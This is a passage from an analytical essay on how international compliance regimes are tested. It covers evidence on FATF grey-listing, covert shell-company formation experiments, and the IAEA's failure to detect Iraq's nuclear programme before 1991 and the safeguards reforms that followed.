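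The political scientist Julia Morse calls this process market enforcement. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that a list can move capital when markets trust the organisation behind it and the listed countries compete for investment. It finds that listing reduced cross-border bank lending to a country by around 15%.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied a wider range of flows, using quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Countries on the list tend to have other troubles that might scare investors away, so they used a machine learning method called lasso to choose among many control variables. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP when FATF listed a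 country. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as bank loans each fell by around 3% of quarterly GDP. Their simpler before-and-after charts show inflows recovering fairly soon after the initial fall.

Other evidence suggests smaller effects, or none. Kida and Paetzold also summarise earlier studies that found little impact, including one of 38 tax havens. Morse's estimate depends on her sample, which contained only ten listed countries because of missing data. With all 47 listed countries included, the fall in bank lending shrinks to about 2% and is no longer statistically significant. There is no significant fall in inward portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid either. A plausible explanation is that banks have dozens of other lists to consult, as well as commercial services that profile individual customers, so they may learn little from FATF's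 list.

The latest large study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026, Inter-American Development Bank), falls in between. It covers 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list. It estimates the average change in the quarters around a listing and separately tests for a sudden break at the date of publication. On average, banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, roughly a sixth to a third of the IMF paper's estimate. The break at publication was 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

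The evaluation's bad news is usually public long before the listing, so banks responding only to information should have adjusted before that break. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute the delay to many banks' reliance on automated systems that reclassify a country only when FATF publishes its list. They also found that only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list, probably because correspondent banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed.

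My best reading of these studies is that listing probably has a real economic cost for some countries, but nobody knows its size with much confidence. The uncertainty may not weaken the threat. A finance minister who believes that listing will cut her country off from foreign banks has reason to act whether or not she is right, and she is unlikely to risk being listed to find out.

### The evidence that countries change

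Morse also found that countries on the list made terrorist financing a crime in line with FATF's standard sooner than other countries did. This is probably the best evidence that listing changes what governments do.

But she counts a country as a success when it adopts the right law, even if no prosecutor ever uses it. Her result is therefore evidence that the list produces technical compliance, which FATF's members mostly have anyway. It doesn't show whether terrorists found it harder to raise money.

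Even for laws, some of the effect of listing may come from help rather than fear, since a listed country gets a written plan and advice from foreign experts. That would fit Chayes and Chayes's argument. But comparing listed with unlisted countries could also understate the effect of the threat. A government that is frightened into passing every law FATF wants during its observation period will never be listed, so a study like this would count it among the countries that FATF did not threaten.

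The studies of capital flows don't show whether listing works, because they measure only how much it hurts a country. A painful penalty can still be useless if governments respond to it with paperwork. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their findings don't address whether the rules reduce money laundering. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance while damaging them economically.

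### Türkiye, from listing to exit

FATF put Türkiye on the grey list in October 2021, two years after a poor evaluation. To get off the list, Türkiye had to do much more than pass laws. Its action plan required it to carry out more inspections in high-risk sectors, punish unregistered money transfer businesses, make more use of financial intelligence, take on more complex money laundering cases and investigate more of the financing behind groups such as Islamic State.

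These are better targets than statutes, but most still measure activity. A country can double its inspections without making its exchange offices any more careful.

FATF removed Türkiye from the grey list in June 2024. Two years later, its plenary adopted a new evaluation that gave the country nearly full marks for laws but only three adequate ratings for results. If the assessors followed the normal timetable, they visited within about a year and a half of the removal.

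The new evaluation shows that a country can complete its action plan, satisfy the visiting team and still be far from having an effective system. It doesn't prove that the exit was a mistake, because an action plan covers a country's worst problems, while the evaluation covers everything, under a methodology that is stricter in some respects. The assessors also work for other FATF governments, so their report is not an outside check on FATF.

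Türkiye's results are also awkward for FATF's richer members. It has three adequate results, as many as Austria and one more than Belgium, and both of those countries reached their results without being grey-listed.

### Charities and poor countries

FATF's standards ask governments to stop terrorists from raising money through charities, and some governments may use this as a reason to restrict their critics. In December 2020, while Türkiye was trying to stay off the grey list, its parliament passed a law that let the interior ministry suspend people who ran associations if they were charged with terrorism offences, without waiting for a conviction. Amnesty International and other groups objected that the Turkish authorities often brought such charges against peaceful activists. FATF later added Türkiye to the list despite the new law.

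This problem differs from that of an unenforced law because the government intended to use its new powers. Pressure from FATF gave it a respectable reason to adopt them.

FATF has tried to discourage this. Türkiye's action plan included ensuring that its supervision of charities did not disrupt legitimate work such as fundraising. In 2023 FATF rewrote its Recommendation on non-profit organisations to call for focused measures based on risk, and in June 2026 it changed another Recommendation so that financial sanctions do not block humanitarian aid. Charities can cite these changes when a government overreaches. Governments are still tempted to do so, because a harsh law is an easy way to look serious about terrorism.

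The other main side effect is that banks leave poor countries. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, particularly those most open to trade and foreign capital. Their data cover only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have moved to informal transfer systems or stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar), which are harder for the authorities to trace. If so, listing could make money laundering easier to hide.

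FATF (2024) responded by changing which countries get priority for review. A country that meets a referral condition now goes forward for review if it is a FATF member, has a high income, or has a financial sector worth more than $10 billion. Countries that the United Nations classes as least developed go forward only if FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, and they can then get two years of observation instead of one. FATF expects the change could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the current round.

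This seems sensible if the main problem in those countries is a shortage of trained staff, which losing a correspondent bank wouldn't fix. But it also takes pressure off some governments that could do more.

### Do large countries face the same threat?

On paper, large countries now face more scrutiny than small ones, because FATF gives its members priority regardless of income. Türkiye and South Africa were both members when FATF listed them, and South Africa came off the list in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). But none of the 18 places on the list today is itself a member, and no G7 country has ever been listed.

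This is partly because the referral conditions mostly count weaknesses, with little regard for how much each one matters to the rest of the world. The United States has ten weak ratings for laws, five short of the threshold, and only two for results. Its low rating for company ownership can't trigger a referral alone, even though criminals anywhere can use an American shell company. This approach is defensible, because the US system works well in many other areas. But one very damaging weakness in a large financial centre can count for less than a dozen ordinary weaknesses in a small one.

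Tom Keatinge, who directs the financial crime centre at RUSI, made a similar point when FATF changed its criteria. He said in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that FATF should also apply higher standards to the international financial centres that still facilitate illicit flows.

The nomination route could in principle deal with such cases. When the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners in 2025, another government could have argued that the United States had seriously weakened its laws. But it would have had to persuade the other members to confront the country whose currency and banks give the grey list much of its force. FATF's public statements need consensus among members in the plenary, where most grey-listed countries have no seat. Even Russia, whose membership FATF has suspended, is not on either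 list.

Even if FATF listed the United States, the market reaction would probably be much weaker than for a country like Papua New Guinea. A bank in Papua New Guinea needs a correspondent bank in New York far more than the New York bank needs its business, and foreign banks could hardly stop dealing in dollars because of a FATF listing.

FATF has other measures for members that don't fix their problems within three years of an evaluation. It can send a high-level mission to meet ministers, then issue a formal statement that the country does not sufficiently comply, and finally consider suspending its membership. These measures depend more on embarrassment than on how banks react, so they might work better on a large economy. The first deadlines of the current round fall in late 2028, and Belgium, with its nine moderate ratings, will be among the first members to reach one.

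## Testing the rules by trying to break them: the shell company experiments

FATF gets most of its information from governments and firms that know they are under review. In 2011 and 2012, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the rules more directly. They wrote to thousands of firms that set up companies for customers and asked for a company whose owner nobody could trace.

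An exercise like this is an outcome test, in which someone independent of the reviewed government checks whether a rule works in practice. Sharman had already run a smaller one himself. *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* (Sharman, 2010) describes his attempts to form companies without proof of identity and then open bank accounts for them.

### The rule and the emails

FATF requires countries to ensure that authorities can get "adequate, accurate and timely" information about who really owns a company (its beneficial owners). *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2012) argues that this depends in practice on the agents who form companies. Police can't obtain information that nobody collected, and the paper identifies only one government register, Jersey's, that recorded beneficial owners. If the agent doesn't ask for identification either, the customer gets a shell company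 (one with no business of its own) that can't be traced to them.

The researchers found 3,773 agents through web searches, nearly half of them in the United States, and sent 7,466 emails to firms in 182 countries. Each email came from one of 21 invented consultants, who wanted to limit his taxes and legal liability, stressed confidentiality and asked what identification he would need. Firms received different versions at random:

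- In the baseline version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand.
- The corruption-risk customer came from a country like Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement.
- The terrorism-risk customer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.
- Some customers mentioned that FATF requires identification, and others added that breaking the rule could bring penalties. For American firms, the threat came from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority.
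- Others offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

Because chance decided who got which email, any difference in the responses that is too large to be luck must come from the wording.

Two people independently coded each reply, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. A firm complied if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. It partially complied if it asked for something weaker, such as an uncertified copy. It failed to comply if it offered a company without asking for any identification.

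### What the agents replied

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none at all. The table shows responses as rounded shares of all emails sent, excluding the US-only part of the experiment.

| Wording | Emails | No reply | Refused | Certified ID | Weaker ID | No ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 45% | 11% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
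| Corruption risk | 429 | 54% | 8% | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58% | 10% | 15% | 11% | 5% |
| FATF rule | 391 | 49% | 9% | 17% | 16% | 9% |
| Rule and penalties | 383 | 50% | 8% | 16% | 19% | 8% |
| Extra payment | 381 | 50% | 12% | 14% | 18% | 6% |

FATF's standards call for firms to look harder at risky customers, but the agents mostly didn't. The corruption-risk customer got fewer replies than the baseline customer, yet he was as likely to get an offer with no ID required. Firms also asked him for certified ID less often, which worried Findley and colleagues, but this mostly reflects the missing replies. Among firms that replied, about a third asked for certified ID in both cases.

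The terrorism-risk customer did have a harder time, although one firm offered to form his company anonymously for an extra $25.

Demands for certified ID fell from 19% to 14% when the customer offered more money. The drop is statistically significant, but the report's summary overstates it by calling it "precipitous". The share of firms that asked for no ID didn't rise. The extra money may have led some firms to check ID less strictly, but there is no sign that it made complete anonymity easier to get.

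Mentioning FATF's rule, with or without the penalties for breaking it, made no significant difference. In the United States, however, mentioning the IRS reduced the share of emails that drew an offer without ID from 11% to 8%. A domestic agency with the power to investigate seems to have been more persuasive than an international body that most agents had probably never dealt with.

The researchers conclude that firms do not break the rule out of ignorance. That may be too strong, because about 70% of firms in a later survey did not know the international standards, and the emails that mentioned the rule also asked for a way around it. An agent might learn more from a regulator's letter than from a customer who mentions a rule because he wants to avoid it.

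### Tax havens did better than rich countries

Findley and colleagues calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 8 firms in OECD countries, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens to get an offer of an untraceable company. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer, while Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States were among the easiest places to get one. In the US-only sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no ID, and only ten replies asked for a certified copy.

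In 2012, a journalist from NPR, the American public radio network, got the same result on a tiny scale. Sharman recounts in Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* that the journalist formed one company in Belize, where the agent followed the identification rule, and one in Delaware, where the agent asked no questions.

The comparison between rich and poor countries is less clear. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed 2,161 of the emails, leaving out the corruption and terrorism versions:

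| Firms in | No reply | Certified ID | No ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries | 47% | 13% | 13% |
| Tax havens | 34% | 37% | 5% |
| Developing countries | 56% | 10% | 8% |

Firms in developing countries were less likely than those in OECD countries to offer a company without asking for any ID, but they were also less likely to meet the full standard. The 2012 report argued that if poor countries can outdo rich ones, the rule can't be very expensive to enforce, so rich countries must be unwilling rather than unable to enforce it. The havens support that argument better than the developing countries do.

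Allred and colleagues suggest that tax havens comply because they earn so much from forming companies and have so little power to resist a FATF blacklisting. If this is right, FATF's threats changed firms' behavior as well as laws, whereas Morse's study of the lists could show only changes in laws. But nobody tested the havens before the pressure began, so it's hard to know how much their compliance improved.

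The havens' average is also not very reassuring, because a launderer can send 25 emails in an afternoon and buy his company wherever the checks are weakest.

### Why the official ratings told a different story

When Allred and colleagues compared their results with FATF's ratings, FATF had rated 160 countries on company ownership and found 84% of them non-compliant or only partially compliant. Both the reviews and the experiment found that most countries fell short, but they differed on which ones.

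A country's rating for company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in how its company formation agents behaved. Ratings for two related rules, on customer checks by banks and by other businesses, explained almost none, even though the second rule covers these agents.

Some of this mismatch is probably noise. The study averaged only nine firms per country, so a couple of careless agents could make a well-run country look bad. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022), Findley, Gullo and colleagues found a closer relationship when they left out places with fewer than ten replies and replaced FATF's ratings with an index of countries' laws on financial secrecy and money laundering. The index explained 17% of the variation, which they call relatively strong, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The United States was by far the most important outlier among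 the major centres, with much better laws than practice. Britain also did worse than its laws suggested and worse than several of its own overseas territories.

There are good reasons for a review and an outcome test to disagree:

- Agents who meet a FATF team know who is asking. The agents in the experiment thought they were talking to a customer.
- A law may not reach the people who matter. In many places, including the United States, anyone could sell companies without a licence, so no supervisor was checking them and reviewers had little to inspect.
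- FATF did not yet rate law and practice separately, so a good statute could partly make up for agents who ignored it.
- Reviewers judge a whole national system, including what the police can find out by other means. The experiment tested only what happens when a stranger asks for a company.

Supervision seems to matter more than the text of the law. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a brief from a network of researchers who run field experiments, says compliance appears to depend critically on whether governments regulate and audit the agents. The 2012 report likewise found near-perfect compliance records in several countries that regulate these agents. The countries were not randomly assigned regulators, so other differences between them could be responsible.

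### A decade later

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with just over 5,400 emails. Many countries had tightened their laws on company ownership since the first experiment, but the results did not improve. According to Findley and colleagues, offers that required no ID rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, while demands for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The one encouraging change was that refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%.

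The researchers are cautious about reading this as a decline, because they searched for agents more thoroughly the second time and the industry had changed, including through the closure of Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak. The safer conclusion is that ten years of new rules produced no visible improvement.

They speculate that one reason is the popularity of public ownership registers with unverified entries. The British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain has since given Companies House, which runs the register, more powers. But Fortune (2024) reported that it accepted false filings that year recording lenders' claims on companies as settled, including some linked to HSBC and NatWest. The following year, the British think tank Tax Policy Associates wrote a program to search the register for companies with fake accounts.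 In three minutes, it found sixteen supposed banks with invented assets (*How criminals are setting up fake banks on Companies House*, 2025). This outcome test is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and it doesn't require deceiving anyone.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman also tested banks, which FATF expects to catch the shell companies that agents let through. They set up companies in places with very different reputations, including New Zealand, Delaware, the Seychelles, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan, and asked around 5,000 banks for accounts. A draft of the study, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), reports 15,563 approaches and a reply rate of 22.7%.

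Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, their summary of the published version, report that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high- and low-risk customers. Banks were also no keener on a company with $30 million of business than on one with $500,000, so greed doesn't explain why they overlooked risk. Findley and his colleagues think that staff follow standard routines, accepting or rejecting a customer and asking for the usual documents without adjusting the checks to the risk. About a third of the banks and other firms that asked for ID did not specify that it had to be the owner's, so a launderer could have satisfied them with an employee's passport.

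This looks a lot like the means–ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell predicted. A bank can collect a passport from every customer, pass an inspection of its files and still not know whose money it is holding.

### Objections to the experiments

The researchers lied to the agents, who had not agreed to take part. They argue that the burden was small, nobody came to harm, the findings could help reduce serious crime and no honest method would have worked, since few firms will admit in a survey to breaking the rules. They estimated that each reply took three to five minutes, which comes to 140 to 230 hours for roughly 2,800 replies. A university ethics board approved the study. The burden on the agents seems justified by the first systematic evidence on the subject.

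The researchers also destroyed the information that identified individual firms. This protected people who had not consented to the experiment, but it prevented regulators from following up on the agents who had offered to break the rule. A government running its own test would have to decide whether to measure compliance or catch offenders.

The bank study avoided most of the deception. Findley and colleagues used real companies, their researchers' real names and true figures for past business, and they did want the accounts. Their reasons were legal as well as ethical, since lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. They still didn't tell the banks about the research. They argue that such secrecy is easier to justify when the subjects are rich and powerful, which is more convincing for an international bank than for a one-person incorporation service.

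The emails to agents stopped before anyone formed a company, so an agent who asked for nothing at first might still have demanded a passport before filing the papers. Allred and colleagues reply that Sharman had earlier pursued 45 firms to the final step and formed three companies, and none of the firms changed its requirements along the way. Agents also told them in interviews that they want all the documents as soon as possible, which would give them little reason to add a demand later. Forty-five firms is not many, but the explanation is plausible.

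Non-replies are harder to interpret. If agents ignored the emails because they suspected a criminal, the rule was working better than the replies suggest. The researchers therefore sent a harmless message to the agents that had never answered, asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers. More than 90% ignored that too, so most of them probably don't answer strangers at all. But some agents were clearly reacting to risk, since the terrorism-risk customer went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the baseline one. Part of that gap may reflect prejudice against his name and nationality rather than careful judgement about terrorist financing.

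The experiments also test only one rule. They don't show how much money criminals launder through shell companies, or whether a passport copy in an agent's files ever helps the police. If a criminal sends a stand-in with a genuine passport, the agent still counts as compliant. The test gives no credit for ownership registers that don't demand proof of identity, and the authors leave open whether that is a fault in their design or in the registers.

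Posing as a customer works here because the rule applies to a simple transaction that any stranger can start by email. It would not work for many of the results FATF cares about, such as whether prosecutors take on difficult cases.

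## Iraq before 1991: inspections that checked only what was declared

Nuclear inspectors can measure the material they are looking for, although they can't pose as customers as the shell company researchers did. A bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors with the right instruments can check how much of either is in a container.

That advantage didn't help much in Iraq. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the IAEA found that Iraq had been working on nuclear weapons for years, partly at a site that the agency's inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared, and Iraq had kept the weapons programme out of its declarations.

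### How the accounting worked

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, five countries may keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire any and must put all nuclear material in their peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards. In 1970 and 1971, the agency's member states negotiated a model for the required "comprehensive safeguards agreements," and Iraq's agreement followed it.

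Under this model, inspectors aimed to detect, in good time, the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material from peaceful use. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) defines this as the amount for which the possibility of making one weapon can't be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The deadline for detection depends on how long a country would need to turn the material into a form usable in a bomb.

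| Material | Significant quantity | Detection deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tons | 1 year |

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it out. A government that diverts separated plutonium from its own stores is much closer to a bomb than one that diverts natural uranium, so inspectors have to detect the diversion sooner.

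They rely mainly on material accounting, which resembles stocktaking in a shop. The operator of a plant measures everything that enters and leaves, and periodically takes a full inventory. The balance between two inventories is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a small plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 112 kg. It should have 48 kg left. If the inventory shows 47 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Some discrepancy is normal, because measurements are imperfect and a little material sticks to pipes. If discrepancies typically come to 1% of the 160 kg the plant handled, or 1.6 kg, a missing kilogram is unremarkable, but a missing 8 kg would be alarming.

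Material accounting gets weaker as plants get bigger. With the same 1% error, a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. Carlson and colleagues note that at very large reprocessing plants, accounting can't detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year.

Inspectors check the operator's books by counting items, weighing containers and sending samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits. By the early 1980s, the agency was also scoring its own work at each facility by how well its inspections could have detected a missing significant quantity on time. The score depended partly on how often inspectors visited and how much of the material they verified.

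These checks can show that a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is where it should be, but not that it is complete, meaning that the country has declared everything it should. The IAEA assumed that a cheating government would have secret plants. It expected to find signs of them at the declared plants, such as a gap in the accounts, but a secret programme with its own supply of uranium would leave no such gap.

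### What Iraq hid

Iraq declared three facilities at Al Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre: two research reactors and a laboratory for making fuel. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes how Iraq used other buildings on the site to separate plutonium, convert uranium and test enrichment equipment. Inspectors had no routine access to those buildings, although some were next door to buildings they inspected.

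The visits were also predictable. Inspectors came every April and November, according to one participant in *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, a discussion among former IAEA staff published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. Between visits, Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for something else.

The larger plants were elsewhere. At Al Tarmiya, Iraq enriched uranium by electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort atoms by weight. It was also developing gas centrifuges, which separate the atoms by spinning uranium gas at high speed. In addition, it was building a plant to make the weapons.

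Iraq broke its agreement by concealing nuclear material, but the agreement allowed it to keep quiet about a surprising amount:

- A government had to give the agency the design of a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Several of Iraq's largest plants, including one for centrifuges, hadn't reached that point when the war began.
- The main reporting rules applied only to uranium pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of cruder uranium concentrate at Al Qaim, which it didn't have to report, and fed it to a secret conversion plant.
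- Governments didn't have to report research or manufacturing that involved no nuclear material, such as making and testing empty centrifuges.
- Exporters didn't have to tell the agency about specialised equipment they sold to Iraq.

Iraq properly declared the uranium concentrate it had imported from Niger and Portugal and didn't misuse it, so an honest account of that material would have shown no discrepancy.

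The inspections met the standards of the time. The IAEA scored its performance only at facilities it had under safeguards, so Iraq's secret plants couldn't lower the score. Inspectors could also miss small experiments inside those facilities, because they were looking for losses of kilograms. In its annual statement for 1986, the IAEA reported no sign that a significant amount of safeguarded material had been diverted in any country, and considered it reasonable to conclude that the material under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. The statement was carefully worded, but a reader could easily have taken it as reassurance about countries rather than about the material they had declared.

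### Why nobody looked elsewhere

Most people at the time believed that the IAEA could verify only what a country declared. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer at the agency from 1985 to 2013, calls this belief "ill-founded". She points out in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the model agreement gives the agency both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use. Its negotiators considered and rejected limiting inspections to the material that a country reported.

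Rockwood seems right about the text of the agreement, but its more detailed half limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities. The agency therefore had a broad duty but limited means of carrying it out, and in practice it treated its duty as covering only what those inspections could check.

The scoring system probably reinforced this, because a manager could raise the score by making sure inspectors completed their visits to a declared reactor but not by worrying about an undeclared one.

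The agency could request a "special inspection" elsewhere if it lacked the information to fulfil its duties. Rosenthal and colleagues say people came to see such a request as confrontational and thought the director general would need a compelling case to make one. That case would have required evidence about a particular place, which inspectors had few ways of getting.

Governments didn't want a more inquisitive agency. Carlson and colleagues quote a view from the period that "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States" looking for secret plants would be universally unacceptable. The former official who recalled the April and November visits says the approach assumed that a country would keep its promise once it had signed the treaty. He objects to blaming the IAEA for a misunderstanding that its member states shared. His objection is partly fair, since governments wrote the rules and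 sat on the agency's board. But the agency also seldom used some of its powers, such as checking whether a facility still matched its declared design.

The IAEA also had very little outside information. It didn't systematically read scientific journals or the press for signs of secret work, and it seems to have assumed that governments with intelligence services would tell it about any cheating. In the year before the war, some of these governments were tracking and blocking Iraq's attempts to buy centrifuge parts, and at least one suspected Al Tarmiya, but they didn't give the agency evidence it could act on. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip would have been enough, because inspectors couldn't have worked out where to go from evidence about purchases.

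The agency also did not use environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory checks the cloth for microscopic traces of nuclear material. Until 1991, only intelligence services used the technique.

The former official thinks that public sources in the late 1980s clearly showed Iraq's interest in centrifuges, so the IAEA could at least have asked questions. But he thinks only broader rights of access would have exposed the electromagnetic programme, because Iraq built most of it at home and told very few people about it. If he is right, a more curious agency would have uncovered part of Iraq's nuclear programme with the powers it already had, but not all of it.

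### What better inspections could find, and what they couldn't force

After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any place, person or document in Iraq at any time. Iraq's first declaration was a single page stating that it had no nuclear programme, even though it had already declared one to the IAEA. PNNL's *Verifying Iraq's Declaration* recounts how Iraq expanded the declaration under repeated questioning, to several thousand pages by about 1997. Wipe samples from Al Tarmiya, which Iraq had described as a factory for electrical equipment, contained traces of nuclear material inconsistent with that description. Tips from governments led inspectors to hidden equipment and to an archive on the weapons programme.

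Only countries that have just lost a war accept terms like these, but the agency soon had the chance to try some of the same techniques in two countries with ordinary agreements.

North Korea's agreement took effect in April 1992. It told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel, on a single occasion. But samples of the plutonium, and wipe samples from the equipment used to handle it, showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The United States then supplied satellite images of two hidden structures that looked like stores for the resulting waste. Analysing that waste would have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had.

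North Korea said that the buildings were military and refused access. In February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, and its board backed the request. The agency had carried out only one before, in Romania at the government's invitation. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the treaty. The board reported it to the Security Council, which also failed to make it comply. Negotiations with the United States produced a freeze on North Korea's main nuclear site, but the freeze eventually collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

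The agency had detected North Korea's cheating under the same kind of agreement that had failed in Iraq, so different habits and techniques clearly mattered. The agency was also lucky that the suspicious activity was at or beside facilities North Korea had declared, where inspectors could collect samples. Even after detecting the cheating, it had no power to make the government tell the truth.

Inspections went much better in South Africa. When it joined the treaty in 1991, IAEA members asked the agency to verify that its declaration was complete as well as correct. South Africa let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary, but did not at first disclose that it had built nuclear weapons. The inspectors investigated a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, under a concrete pad used for vehicle repairs, and found discrepancies in the country's inventory. Rosenthal and colleagues think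 that pressure from the agency contributed to South Africa's announcement in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Inspectors then interviewed people who had worked on the programme, and eventually found no sign that the country's declaration of nuclear material was incomplete.

Richard Hooper, who managed the IAEA's reform programme, compared South Africa and North Korea in an IAEA (2003) article. He argued that checking whether a country's first declaration is complete can take more cooperation than any agreement requires, because inspectors may need to see people and places that the government has no duty to show them. South Africa provided that help throughout, while North Korea provided a lot of it at first and much less once the inspectors found problems.

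### Repairing the rules

The IAEA's board made some changes quickly. In 1992, it told countries to provide the designs of new facilities much earlier and confirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections at undeclared places. It said these should happen only "on rare occasions" and did not mention intelligence from governments, which disappointed Germany and Belgium. When the agency showed the board American satellite images of North Korea in 1993, the members were "stunned to silence", according to Rosenthal and colleagues.

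In 1993 the agency began a broader reform, Programme 93+2, which it hoped to finish in two years. One part consisted of measures it could take under existing agreements, such as environmental sampling at declared sites, unannounced inspections and analysis of everything it knew about a country. The other part needed new legal authority and became the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997.

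The changes addressed most of the weaknesses that Iraq had exploited:

| What helped Iraq | What changed |
|---|---|
| Inspectors saw only agreed points in declared facilities | Under the Protocol, they can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice |
| A new plant could stay secret until 180 days before nuclear material arrived | Since 1992, countries have had to provide designs much earlier |
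| The agency learned little about uranium from Iraq's own mines | The Protocol covers uranium from mines to waste |
| Research and manufacturing without nuclear material went unreported | The Protocol requires information about much of this work |
| Exporters didn't report specialised equipment | Under the Protocol, they report sales of listed nuclear items |
| The agency didn't take environmental samples | It can now take them at declared sites and, under the Protocol, elsewhere |

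Under the Protocol, inspectors can also ask to visit places away from nuclear sites if they have a question or find an inconsistency. These powers are still much weaker than those they had in Iraq after the war, and the former official complains that press reports wrongly describe the Protocol as "anytime, anywhere" access. If Iraq had accepted the Protocol in the 1980s, inspectors could probably have exposed the secret work at Al Tuwaitha by visiting the neighbouring buildings. A centrifuge workshop in an ordinary industrial district would have been harder to find, because inspectors would have needed a reason to go there.

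Governments weakened the Protocol during the negotiations. Countries with large nuclear industries worried about cost and intrusion, and developing countries feared that more money for inspections would mean less technical assistance for them. According to a paper that Rosenthal and colleagues cite, Germany supported the Protocol only after President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. Early in the talks, countries dropped an American proposal to report dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. They also agreed to routinely report exports but not imports, so the agency can't systematically check one country's records against another's.

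The biggest limitation is that a country can refuse to sign. A government with something to hide has more reason to refuse, but refusal does not prove concealment, since countries have also objected on grounds of sovereignty or cost. Most countries have accepted the Protocol. At the end of June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with it in force, 138 of which also had comprehensive agreements. Guinea and Somalia joined those 138 in 2026, which should bring the number with both to 140.

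### A yearly conclusion about each country

The Protocol gave the IAEA enough information to try, for the first time, to determine each year whether all nuclear material in a country had remained in peaceful use. To reach what it calls the "broader conclusion", the agency must find no sign that the country has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities.

For the second part, analysts compare what a country says with everything else the agency knows. According to Hooper's article, they check, for example, whether the country has mined and imported about as much uranium as its declared activities use, whether its research fits its stated plans, and whether environmental samples match the work a laboratory is supposed to be doing. They also work out every plausible way the country could obtain material for a weapon, and look for signs of each. Senior managers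 review the resulting report. Hooper writes that this was the first time the safeguards department had systematically written down the basis for its conclusions.

The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states in its report for 2025, as the EU (2026) noted in a statement to the board in June. It was still evaluating another 63 that had the Protocol in force. IAEA figures for 2024 also show 75, including Morocco for the first time. Progress looks better among states with nuclear facilities. Carlson and colleagues report that by 2018 the agency had reached the conclusion for 42 of the 53 such states that had a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol in force, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers.

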